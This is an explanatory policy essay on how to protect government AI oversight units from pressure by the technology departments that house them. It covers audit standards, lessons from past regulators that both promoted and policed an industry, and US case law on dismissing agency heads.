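# Structural Independence for AI Oversight Units Inside Executive Agencies

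## What an AI oversight unit is and how its department can influence it

An AI oversight unit is a government office that reviews, tests or audits AI systems and reports what it finds. Governments often put such an office inside the department that promotes or runs the technology. Suppose a city's technology commissioner has bought software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, and wants it running by spring. An algorithm office in the same department tests the software and finds that it flags many honest claimants. The staff who must report this finding work for the commissioner, who controls their budget and can decide whether anyone outside the department reads the report.

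The commissioner runs a technology department, meaning a ministry, agency or city office that promotes, buys or runs AI and other technology. The algorithm office is a nested unit, because it is legally part of a larger department whose head has authority over it. The department also has deployment goals, which means it aims to get AI adopted quickly and widely, in government or in the economy. Such goals are legitimate; an agency with a long backlog of claims, for example, has good reason to want faster software. But a bad test result can mean that the tester's boss has to delay the launch.

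Auditors faced this problem long before AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and writes the standards that government auditors follow. *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024) uses the term "structural threat" for the danger that an audit office's place within government will affect its ability to work and report objectively. GAO gives the example of an audit function within the reporting line of the area it audits, and the algorithm office is in the same position.

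Lawmakers can respond with insulation, the legal features that make it harder for political superiors to steer an office. For-cause protection, for example, lets a superior dismiss the unit's head only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, not for disagreement. Formal independence is the independence a unit has in law, while independence in practice is how far it acts against its superiors' wishes when its findings call for it.

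Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, drew this distinction for regulatory agencies, and Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, compared formal independence with independence in practice at sixteen European regulators. They scored formal independence from legal provisions such as the head's term of office, the dismissal procedure and the source of the budget. They measured independence in practice by factors such as how often the regulator dealt with politicians and how much influence politicians had over its budget. The formal score accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the practical one. Germany's financial supervisor acted more independently than its legal position would suggest, while the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong legal protection but less independence in practice. The sample is small, and because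 lawmakers had already taken all sixteen agencies out of direct ministerial control, the comparison reveals little about an office with almost no legal protection.

### Government systems and company models

Some oversight units review the government's own AI. They include city algorithm offices, such as New York City's, and the chief AI officers that US federal agencies must have. The threat to their independence comes from their own department's goals for deploying AI. Colleagues chose and paid for the system under review, and may have announced it, so an adverse finding also reflects badly on them.

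National AI institutes, by contrast, test models that companies build. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes them as state-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems before or alongside release. Britain, Japan and the United States set up the first institutes, and the U.S. federal testing center belongs to the Commerce Department. An institute's parent department may still want the developer to invest in the country, or fear that a harsh result will slow adoption. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) interviewed a Canadian expert who did not expect an economy-wide AI law there and attributed Canada's preference for governing sector by sector to its policy of prioritizing commercialization.

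AI developers also have leverage over an oversight unit. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit. A company that dislikes a published result can decline next time, so the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it tests. Gilardi and Maggetti measure independence from regulated firms as well as from politicians because both have reasons to influence a regulator.

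GAO's auditing rules fit reviews of government systems better than they fit model testing. They require auditors to be independent of the party responsible for whatever is being audited, but not of the party that requested the audit. GAO therefore accepts that an internal audit office can be independent of an outside contractor, if nothing else impairs its independence. By the same rule, a ministry's institute appears independent when it tests a company's model. The ministry may still want a good result, and GAO addresses that possibility separately under "undue influence", which covers pressure from outside the audit organization.

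### The path of an adverse finding

To reach a finding about the fraud software, the algorithm office first needs access to the software, records of its past decisions and time with the staff who run it, all of which other parts of the department control. Even GAO, an auditor backed by Congress, can be refused. For its *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a review of the AI rules that bind US agencies, officials at the White House budget and science offices declined to meet the auditors, although the science office sent written comments.

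A superior can also shape the test before it begins. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) surveyed 204 academics who had done commissioned research for the British government, mostly evaluations of its policies. Of the reports, 50 percent supported the policy when the department set the research questions, compared with 23 percent when the researchers set them. Pressure may not explain the whole gap, since departments might specify questions more tightly for programs that are already going well. But one respondent described civil servants changing an entire case-study sample in a way that favored people sympathetic to the policy.

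While the test is running, the department head can cut the unit's budget, leave posts vacant or move its best analyst to another project. GAO counts restricted funds and outside interference in assignments, pay and promotion as undue influence. Outsiders would find it hard to recognize these moves as undue influence, because each has an ordinary administrative explanation and can be made without mentioning the fraud software.

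The British academics most often described interference at the next stage, the draft. Just over half said the department had asked for at least one substantial change, meaning a change to the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. Of the 89 who described their response, 74 percent reached a compromise, 20 percent made the changes as asked and 5 percent made none. In the United States, *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) surveyed members of the American Evaluation Association. About 42 percent of respondents had been pressured to misrepresent findings, usually to make results look better. They believed that misrepresentation followed in 16 percent of the episodes. The response rate was 37 percent, and people who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to answer.

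These surveys cover program evaluators, and a nested unit is probably in a worse position. *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017) found that in all four countries it compared, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. In a nested unit, that person may also own the AI system under review. LSE GV314 Group and Page found no significant link between the pressure British academics reported and how favorable their reports were, but those academics had university jobs to return to, while a nested unit's staff may depend on the department for their next promotion. When the LSE group coded 215 published reports, 62 percent of those by the government's own researchers were favorable, against 52 percent of those by academics, though the numbers were too small for statistical significance.

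A department can influence an oversight unit without applying any pressure. LSE GV314 Group and Page use the word "docility" for researchers who give the sponsor what it wants without being asked. An analyst who expects a bad reaction may pick an easier test, or soften a paragraph before anyone else sees it. Neither choice leaves a record, so the absence of recorded interference is weak evidence that a unit is independent.

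Once the report is final, the department head can hold it back, and a delay is often enough to keep it from changing the decision. If the software launches in April and the report comes out in September, the city has already trained its staff and stopped some people's benefits, and reversing the decision is much harder than postponing it would have been.

A superior can also act against the unit itself by dismissing its head or by using reorganization power, the authority to rename, merge, move, shrink or close an office. These steps attract more notice than a late report, but they affect every later finding because the people who remain know what happened. The ease of taking them depends partly on the unit's legal basis, which is the memo, executive order, statute or charter that created it. The UK institute has no basis in legislation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026)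 reports that the government renamed it within 15 months of its founding and narrowed its work toward national security. The paper attributes the change of scope to a political decision rather than a technical one. That is different from punishing the institute for a test result, but it shows that the government faced few obstacles to changing the institute's work.

GAO lists seven legal protections that can make an audit office independent of the government body it audits, and expects an office that relies on this list to have all of them. These protections address most of the methods of influence described above.

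| Point of intervention | What a superior can do | Matching protection in GAO's list |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Withhold the system, its records or its operators | Access to records, documents and officials |
| Scope and timing | Narrow the test or shorten the time for it | No interference with the start, scope, timing or completion of the work |
| Money | Cut the budget | None |
| Posts | Block hiring, reassign staff | Sole authority over the unit's own personnel |
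| Report | Rewrite it, delay it or hold it back | No interference with findings or with the manner and timing of reports; regular reports to a legislature or other independent body |
| Head of the unit | Dismiss the head | The agency must report the removal and its reasons to the legislature |
| The unit itself | Abolish it | The audited body may not abolish the unit |

The gap on funding is odd, since GAO treats restricted funding as a threat. The dismissal rule is weaker than for-cause protection because it lets the agency remove the head for any reason, as long as it reports that reason. GAO asks less of internal auditors. They must answer to the top of the organization, sit outside the management of the area they audit and be insulated enough from pressure to report without fear of reprisal. But GAO considers them independent only for internal reporting. A nested AI unit with that status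 could warn the commissioner honestly but would have no secure way to warn the public.

### How governments have placed AI oversight

*Options for an AI Governance Entity*, a 2023 draft from the US policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that an office in an existing department would probably be cheaper than a new agency and could use the department's expertise and legal authority. But it warns that the department's existing mission could constrain the office's perspective.

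In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a study of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced AI models, including Kenya, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The laws and policy documents they examined name 144 public bodies with some part in governing AI. Ministries and departments are the largest group, at 53, followed by 33 sector regulators. Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those are institutes with no enforcement powers. Close to four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they took on AI.

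Eleven of the jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. No document names any of these eleven bodies, including the AI Office, as the monitor for breaches of a prohibition, which is a rule that bans some use, capability or outcome of AI. Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. An institute without enforcement powers has an effect mainly through its published reports, so a superior who controls publication controls most of what the institute can do.

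Five researchers built the dataset between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They searched official sources and included 101 documents that passed an eight-step relevance test. An AI model helped extract many of the provisions, and the researchers checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed each jurisdiction's findings. For each public body, the team recorded its type, founding date, legal origin, the scope of its AI mandate, whether it existed before its AI role, and whether it had enforcement powers.

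That coding does not record a body's parent department or who can dismiss its head, so the study does not establish how many of the eleven institutes are nested. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) notes that some institutes sit inside government departments and others are independent of government, but gives no count. The 53 ministries show that much AI oversight runs through departments with other aims, but this is only suggestive evidence of nesting. Schwab and colleagues also recorded powers as written, but not staff or budgets. They left out defense and national security, and they missed any body not named in their set of documents.

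The sample excludes the United States and China. In the United States, GAO identified ten executive-branch groups that oversee or advise on federal AI. Most belong to the Executive Office of the President or report to it. One, the AI Center of Excellence, is in the technology arm of the General Services Administration and advises agencies on buying and using AI. Congress created some groups by statute, while others rest on an executive order or a White House committee's decision. The list does not include the federal testing center. The duties GAO describes are mostly to coordinate, advise and promote, and none of the ten groups has the stated task of testing an AI system and publishing the result.

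## Choosing whether the unit sits inside the technology department

The technology department is the obvious host for a mayor's new algorithm office, because it already has the engineers, the contracts and the system passwords. The mayor could instead set up a separate office that reports to the city council, an auditor or the mayor's own staff. That office would have to request everything it wants to see. Researchers have not settled which works better for AI, but they have long studied the same choice in nuclear power, transport, banking and oil.

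### Why politicians give up control

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews research on how governments organize regulatory agencies and finds several explanations for why politicians create offices they cannot control. One is credible commitment. A government may promise a telephone company stable rules and then change them once the company has laid its cables. A company that foresees this may decide not to build. The promise becomes believable if the government hands the rules to an agency that it cannot easily overrule, and there is some evidence that firms invest more under independent regulators. A promise to publish test results has the same weakness, because a minister can make it sincerely and regret it months later when a result is bad.

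Politicians also expect to lose office eventually. The political scientist Terry Moe and others have described agency structure as a way for current winners to protect their policies from the next government. On this account, leaders insulate an agency when they fear their successors, and a mayor who expects ten more years in power has little reason to do so. Moe also argued that politicians sometimes make agencies inefficient on purpose, because a slow agency is easier to control. An existing arrangement may reflect an old political bargain, so its survival is poor evidence that it works.

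Another reason for independence is that it encourages expertise. An analyst has less reason to do a four-month test well if the commissioner can easily discard it. Carrigan and Poole add that expertise can itself make a unit more independent, since politicians find it harder to overrule people who plainly know more than they do.

The legal scholar Rachel Barkow was concerned that industry could put pressure on an agency through politicians. A few companies with a great deal at stake can lobby a minister, who then presses the regulator. Barkow's remedies include limits on staff moving between the agency and more political parts of government. Such limits are directly relevant to a unit inside the technology department, because its analysts may hope for their next job in the division whose software they are testing.

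Agencies can be more or less insulated from political control. In *Political Control and the Forms of Agency Independence*, Lewis and Selin examined the statutes behind 321 US federal agencies and bureaus and found wide variation in the features that affect this control. A unit inside a department could therefore have better legal protection than a separate unit with a carelessly drafted statute.

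The law may not be an agency's main protection. In Pond's formal model (*Biased politicians and independent agencies*, 2021), citizens cannot judge whether a reform improves an agency. When they think politicians are often biased, they assume any reform is self-serving and punish it, so politicians leave the agency alone. This could protect a central bank but would do little for an algorithm office that most voters have never heard of.

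### How a department neglects the goal it cannot measure

A department can put too little effort into safety even if nobody applies pressure. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains this with the economics of delegation. A principal, such as Congress, gives an agent, such as a federal agency, several tasks and rewards it for the results the principal can observe. Suppose more work on one task makes another harder, and the principal can measure only one of them accurately. The agent will put its effort into the measurable task, because work on the other earns little credit and reduces the credit it can earn from the measurable one.

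Both conditions matter. If the hard-to-measure goal helped with the main one, the agency would pursue it anyway. Biber argues that the distortion arises even when the agency's staff want what Congress wants, if Congress cannot be sure of this and has to rely on measurements. The agency need not be lazy or under an industry's influence.

A technology department meets both conditions. The mayor can count launches and processing times, but nobody can easily count the honest claimants who escaped a false accusation because someone tested the fraud software properly. Each week of testing also delays the launch.

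Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which Congress told in 1960 to manage the national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water and wildlife. The service continued to favor timber and was slow to gather information about its performance on the other goals. Biber traces this partly to the foresters' training and the service's strong culture, and partly to Congress, which kept asking for more timber sales. Many observers attribute the eventual change to outside pressure, especially lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act.

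The usual remedy is to give the neglected goal to a separate agency, which can hire and train people who care about it. Biber thinks this has limited use because many decisions involve both goals. Biber writes that it would be silly to have different agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. They would need a coordinator, who would face the original conflict.

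Launching the fraud software involves a conflict between speed and accuracy. If the city moves its testers out of the technology department, that conflict remains, but the mayor has to resolve it. This may be an improvement, because when the testers work for the commissioner, the commissioner can settle the matter before anyone else learns of the disagreement.

Biber also describes ways to involve an outside agency while leaving the decision with the department. The agency may only be allowed to comment, which Biber calls the "agency as lobbyist" model, or it may be able to block the decision, as the "agency as regulator". Blocking power is more likely to protect the neglected goal, but it brings more disputes and litigation. A separate algorithm office that can only comment must rely on persuasion, and its distance from the commissioner does not make it more persuasive.

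### Weighing access against independence

The best argument for putting the unit inside the technology department is early access. Staff there hear about a system while it is still a proposal, when problems are easier to fix. They can read the contract before anyone signs it, and they know which engineer to ask. A separate office may first learn of the system from a press release. But a unit inside the department has this access only while its colleagues cooperate, and the commissioner can tell them to stop cooperating.

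The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) shows how easily information gets lost between offices. Until 2010, this Interior Department agency collected oil and gas revenue and regulated offshore drilling. When its offshore staff found errors in companies' reported production figures, the companies submitted corrections. Federal auditors found in 2008 that the offshore staff did not pass these corrections on to the royalty staff, who needed them to check payments. Carrigan's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, also cites a 2007 review of royalties from wells on land, which found delays and errors where three separate bureaus had to share data. The reviewers considered offshore royalties more straightforward because only one bureau was involved.

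Shared expertise is another benefit, but it carries a related risk. At a congressional hearing in 2010, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Paul Volcker, a former chairman, defended its role in supervising banks. Supporters argued that contact with banks gave the central bank better information for setting monetary policy. Opponents replied that the Federal Reserve might protect struggling banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Both arguments could be right. An algorithm office inside the technology department would understand the fraud software better than outsiders do, but its boss would have more reason to hide the software's faults.

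Nesting is also cheaper, as the Special Competitive Studies Project's draft observed, since a separate office needs its own lawyers, recruiters and secure computers. It also keeps the unit under democratic control, because voters elect the mayor, who appoints the commissioner, who directs the unit. Carrigan and Poole treat the loss of accountability as a real drawback of independence. In the United States, for instance, the White House for decades reviewed the draft rules of executive agencies but not those of independent ones. An executive order extended the review to independent regulators in February 2025.

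This objection is strongest against an agency that issues binding rules. An office that only tests and reports takes no decision away from elected officials, and the department can publish a reply if the office makes a mistake. Voters also cannot hold a commissioner to account for a finding they never see. Some scholars in Carrigan and Poole's review would instead secure accountability through procedures that require an agency to give reasons, accept peer review and answer complaints. A city could impose those duties on a separate algorithm office.

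A hypothetical example shows how access and independence trade off. Suppose ten of a city's AI systems are harmful. A unit inside the technology department spots nine of them, but the department acts on only 40 percent of its warnings, so the city stops 3.6 systems on average. A separate unit has poorer access and spots only five, but officials act on 80 percent of its warnings, perhaps because the council hears them too, so the city stops four. The inside unit would do better only if the department acted on more than about 44 percent of its warnings.

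The answer depends on the assumptions. The table also includes a nested unit whose staff don't report two awkward findings, and a separate unit with a legal right to see records.

| Invented case | Harmful systems in its warnings | Share of warnings that lead to action | Harmful systems the city stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested unit | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Nested unit that withholds two findings | 7 | 40% | 2.8 |
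| Separate unit | 5 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Separate unit with a right to records | 7 | 80% | 5.6 |

The original nested unit would do better than a separate unit with good access only if the department acted on more than 62 percent of the nested unit's warnings.

The calculation treats all ten systems as equally harmful, which probably makes the nested unit look more effective than it is. A department can easily accept warnings about small projects and ignore the one about the fraud software that the mayor has already announced. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, and it may understate the value of an early warning, which a department is more likely to heed because the fix is still cheap. A designer could replace the invented percentages with local evidence. The department's security reviewers and internal auditors have presumably objected to launches before, and its records should show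 how often those objections changed anything.

### Regulators that shared a home with promoters

Several governments have given one organization a dual mandate to promote an activity and guard against its harms, and later abandoned the arrangement. The US Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear power and regulated its safety. Through the 1960s and early 1970s, critics complained that its safety rules were too weak. Congress split the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

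In 1974, Congress decided to take the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department. The board is the closest of these examples to an AI oversight unit, because it investigates accidents, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but does not regulate. When it began work inside the department in 1967, it relied on the department for administrative support, but the law already let it reach its own conclusions. In the Independent Safety Board Act, Congress reasoned that the board might have to criticize other agencies, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was wholly separate from them. The act is good evidence of what Congress believed, but it does not show whether the board's reports became franker after the move.

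Japan placed its nuclear safety regulator inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima Daiichi meltdowns in March 2011, critics blamed this arrangement for lax oversight. By August the government had announced a new regulator, to be attached instead to the Environment Ministry, which did not have the job of promoting the industry. The new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, opened in September 2012.

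The best-known American case is MMS, which leased offshore tracts to oil companies, collected revenue from them and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. A month later Ken Salazar, the Interior Secretary, announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". All three successor bodies stayed in the Interior Department, so leasing and safety had different directors but still answered to the same secretary.

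These histories show that the danger is plausible and that governments took it seriously. They cannot show how much a dual mandate raises the risk of failure, because people chose most of these cases after something had gone wrong. Carrigan points to the availability heuristic, the tendency to think that memorable events are more common than they are. Biber argues that every federal agency has to balance several goals, so anyone who starts with a disaster and looks back for conflicting goals is likely to find some.

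A fair test would also count the agencies that combined promotion and safety without a disaster, and the disasters that happened under separate regulators. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, happened in 1979, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been separate for four years. Before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, it used accounting tricks to hide its debts. Neither the New York Federal Reserve Bank nor the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped this, although the Commission had no monetary policy to protect.

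A record with few accidents doesn't prove much either. Offshore oil spills were at historically low levels until the last year of MMS, and Carrigan warns that this may only have hidden the danger of a rare, extreme accident. A single case is more useful for tracing how a failure happened. If documents show that a manager suppressed a warning to protect a lease sale, then the conflict did harm in that case, but we still don't know how often it does so elsewhere.

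### Results from 144 agencies

Carrigan looked for a broader pattern in the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which President George W. Bush's budget office used to grade nearly all federal programs between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan took the part of each grade that measured whether a program achieved its goals, averaged it over the years, and combined the results for each agency, giving more weight to programs with larger budgets. This produced scores out of 100 for 144 agencies. Thirty-eight combined regulation with at least one other kind of program, 11 only regulated, and 95 did not regulate.

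The agencies with mixed functions did worse, averaging 47.9 points compared with 56.9 for the other two groups together. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for funding and political leaning, and it stayed the same size among agencies within the same department. Most other combinations, such as research with grant-making, had no significant effect.

So far this supports the critics of dual mandates. But their explanation implies that the agency sacrifices regulation for its other work, and the scores do not show that. Agencies with mixed functions did about equally badly at both, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programs and 48.2 on the rest.

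Carrigan then tested whether confusion about goals explained the performance gap, using federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008. In agencies with mixed functions, 29 percent of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent in other agencies. Accounting for this difference reduced the performance gap by only 14 percent. Carrigan suggests that coordination may explain part of the rest, because governments tend to combine functions that depend on each other, and such functions are hard to manage under any structure.

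The evidence has limits for designing an AI office. Carrigan's mixed group includes any agency with a regulatory program and some other program, whether or not the two conflict, so it is much broader than agencies that promote the industry they police. The president's budget office gave the grades, and agencies with a conservative reputation tended to get higher ones. Carrigan adjusted for political leaning, but the grades measure success at agreed goals, not whether an agency told its superiors something they did not want to hear.

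Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives conflict a larger role. It finds that federal agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the people or firms their programs affect. A ministry is in a similar position when it asks an AI developer to invest in the country while its institute tests the developer's models.

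### What went wrong at the drilling regulator

Carrigan's study of MMS separates two conflicts that the agency's critics usually treated as one. The critics argued, first, that collecting oil revenue would make an agency reluctant to restrict drilling, but Carrigan found little sign of this. The revenue staff were mostly accountants and auditors based in Colorado, while most of the engineers and scientists working on drilling were in Louisiana. Congress criticized the revenue division far more than the offshore one. MMS could also keep some lease income to cover its costs, which looked like an incentive to be lenient. But that income was rent on tracts that were not yet producing oil, so if anything the agency gained by holding production back.

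The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same division did both. The Interior Department had combined them deliberately. Before 1982, one bureau prepared and sold offshore leases and another supervised the drilling, and a congressional committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Carrigan accepts that combining the work made it possible for leasing to crowd out safety, and does not deny that MMS was lax. Some of the agency's scientists told reporters that managers routinely overruled their findings about environmental risk. MMS also began discussing safety management systems with the industry in 1991, but they became mandatory only after the agency was broken up in 2010.

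Carrigan disputes that a conflict between two goals explains why leasing took priority. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents wanted more offshore oil. Congress waived royalties to encourage deepwater drilling, and in 2006 it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Budget increases went mainly to leasing and the search for oil, and Congress held no hearings on offshore safety regulation. Opinion polls also shifted in favor of more drilling. Carrigan doubts that a separate safety regulator would have acted very differently, because it would have answered to the same politicians. If it had resisted them, critics might have called it a rogue agency.

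This is a strong argument against expecting too much from a reorganization. If the mayor and the council both want the fraud software by spring, moving the algorithm office out of the technology department will not protect it from them. But Carrigan's argument is about a regulator with power to restrict drilling, and it applies less well to an office whose job is to report. A separate science office could have published the warnings that managers inside MMS reportedly overruled, even though it could not have stopped the lease sales. If Congress had then ignored the warnings, it would have done so publicly. Carrigan also concedes that a split can help if it actually shields officials from pressure.

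### Arrangements between the two

A department can partly separate two groups within it. Carrigan and Poole list the usual methods, such as putting the groups in different buildings, hiring them from different professions and giving them separate computer systems. At MMS, this kind of separation kept revenue collection from weakening safety regulation, but it also contributed to the lost production figures. The tradeoff is worse for an algorithm office. Separation protects testers from the colleagues who built the software, but it removes some of the early access that made nesting attractive and leaves the commissioner in charge of both groups.

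The city could instead follow Japan and attach the unit to a body that has no deployment goals, such as the city auditor. The unit would still share lawyers and recruiters with its host, and its new boss would have no launch to defend. The unit would lose everyday contact with the engineers, although a few of its staff could work in the technology department while reporting to the auditor. The choice of parent department is also an issue in Ireland's dispute over its AI office.

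Where lawmakers are free to choose, the evidence modestly favors placing the unit in an office that has no goals for deploying AI, mainly because a law can make up for poor access more easily than for a reluctant commissioner. A law can require the technology department to announce planned systems and hand over its records, but it cannot make the commissioner welcome a bad result. A unit that has to stay inside the department therefore needs legal limits on what the commissioner can do to it.

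## Setting how the unit's head is appointed and dismissed

Suppose the city keeps its algorithm office inside the technology department, and the commissioner asks the office's head for a less critical report on the fraud software. If the commissioner can replace the head the same day, the head knows before writing the first draft that refusing may only bring in someone more compliant.

Lawmakers can make replacement harder in several ways, and they can combine them.

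| Arrangement | What a commissioner must do to remove the head | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Service at will | Nothing beyond giving the order | It offers no protection |
| Fixed term | Wait for the term to end, if the law bars earlier dismissal | A head who wants a second term has to please whoever grants it |
| For-cause protection | Show a reason that the law accepts, such as neglect of duty | The commissioner can look for a pretext |
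| Advance notice to the legislature | Tell the council, usually with reasons, and wait | The council may do nothing |
| Appointment by someone else | Persuade the mayor, council or auditor to act | That person may also want the software launched |
| Civil service status | Follow the procedure for dismissing a career employee, who can appeal | The government may reclassify the post |

A fixed term may not be enough to protect the unit's head from early dismissal. American judges disagree about whether a term of years prevents it, and they did so again in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The dissent cites research finding that early Americans understood a fixed term to rule out earlier dismissal. The majority points to James Madison's 1789 proposal that the Comptroller of the Treasury serve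 for a set number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". Madison wanted the comptroller to need the Senate's consent for each new term, and so to depend on the Senate as well as the President. That kind of dependence is a drawback in an algorithm office. A single long term avoids it, provided the law also limits early dismissal.

Whoever appoints the head can usually dismiss the head too. Under an old principle of American law, the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official unless a statute provides otherwise. So if the city auditor appoints the head of the algorithm office, the commissioner loses both powers.

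For-cause protection helps a poorly chosen official as much as a conscientious one, so a city might also require technical qualifications. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, gives the example of William Humphrey, who joined the FTC in 1925 after losing a Senate race. Humphrey's main qualifications seem to have been party loyalty and perhaps close ties to lumber companies that the FTC had recently investigated.

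### How US law on dismissal changed

The Constitution limits which of these protections Congress can use for federal offices. Article II gives "the executive Power" to the president but does not mention dismissal. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent and described a broad power to remove executive officers.

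Humphrey's own case narrowed that power. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed him two years into a seven-year term without giving any of the reasons the law required, and after his death his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against the president. It held that Congress could protect the FTC's members because the agency's work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The Court regarded the FTC's investigations and reports to Congress, for example, as help to the legislature. It also reasoned that an official who serves at someone's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person.

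Three later cases dealt with other kinds of office:

- *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) upheld for-cause protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated suspected crimes by senior officials. The Court asked whether the protection interfered too much with the president's own duties, and decided that it did not.
- *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) struck down two layers of protection. Members of a board that oversees accounting firms had for-cause protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose own members the Court also treated as protected from the president.
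- *Seila Law* (2020) struck down for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

After *Seila Law*, the Court recognized only two exceptions to the president's power to dismiss officials, one for expert commissions without substantial executive power and one for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. An inferior officer has some government authority but answers to a superior who is below the president. Congress can let a department head appoint such officers without a Senate vote.

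In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States. The president must therefore be able to dismiss its commissioners at will.

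The ruling probably applies well beyond the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, concludes that the president can now likely dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a member of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors, could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. The president had tried to dismiss her over allegations that she made false statements on mortgage documents before she took office. The law allows dismissal only "for cause", and the Court ruled for Cook because the president had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond. It also upheld the Federal Reserve's protection, citing early national banks that the president did not control.

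An AI testing office has no obvious eighteenth-century predecessor, so it probably cannot rely on that exception. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between *Cook* and *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

*Cook* is still useful to anyone drafting for-cause protection, because the Court had to decide what "cause" means when a law does not define it. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that only ineligibility or poor performance in office counted. The Court rejected both definitions and said that cause depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. A president may not use a minor misstep as an excuse to install someone "more congenial". Otherwise,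 the Court reasoned, a governor would worry about pretexts when deciding what to say and how to vote. The head of an algorithm office might have the same worry when deciding how to describe a bad error rate.

Before dismissal, the official must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to reply and a deadline to reply by, but the Court did not require a full trial. A city could write these steps and a list of acceptable reasons for dismissal into its law, instead of leaving a judge to infer them later.

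### The dispute over accountability

The majority in *Slaughter* argued that dismissal at will keeps government answerable to voters. The Constitution puts one person, the president, in charge of the executive branch, and the officials who help do that job use power that belongs to the president. If the president cannot dismiss them, they can use it against the president's wishes, and voters cannot tell whom to blame for the result. Roberts added that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because it may become more obedient to Congress.

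Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, agreed that accountability matters but denied that it outranks everything else. She argued that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that officials who fear dismissal may become servile. Presidents could already influence the FTC by choosing its chair, using the budget process to affect its policies and dismissing commissioners who performed badly, and its priorities did change from one administration to the next. Sotomayor would have let Congress and the presidents who signed these laws strike the balance. The majority replied that this approach has no clear limit, since Congress could then protect the heads of ordinary departments from dismissal too.

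The majority's argument is weaker against an office that only publishes test results, since such an office takes no decision away from elected officials. Roberts quotes Alexander Hamilton, who favored a single president partly because the public could then discover misconduct more easily. A report on faulty fraud-detection software also helps the public discover misconduct.

### What the ruling leaves open for a nested unit

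*Slaughter* was about commissioners whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The head of a nested unit usually ranks lower, as either an inferior officer appointed by the department head or a career civil servant. The majority did not decide what protection from removal Congress may give to either.

In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court held that Congress could restrict the dismissal of an inferior officer appointed by a department head, and it upheld similar protection in *Morrison* a century later. But *Slaughter* also relies on Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the president down to the lowest officers. Sotomayor warned that this reasoning does not obviously stop at senior officials, and noted that the government's lawyer did not deny it. The Congressional Research Service says the ruling may raise the question of whether a president can bypass a department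 head and dismiss an inferior officer directly.

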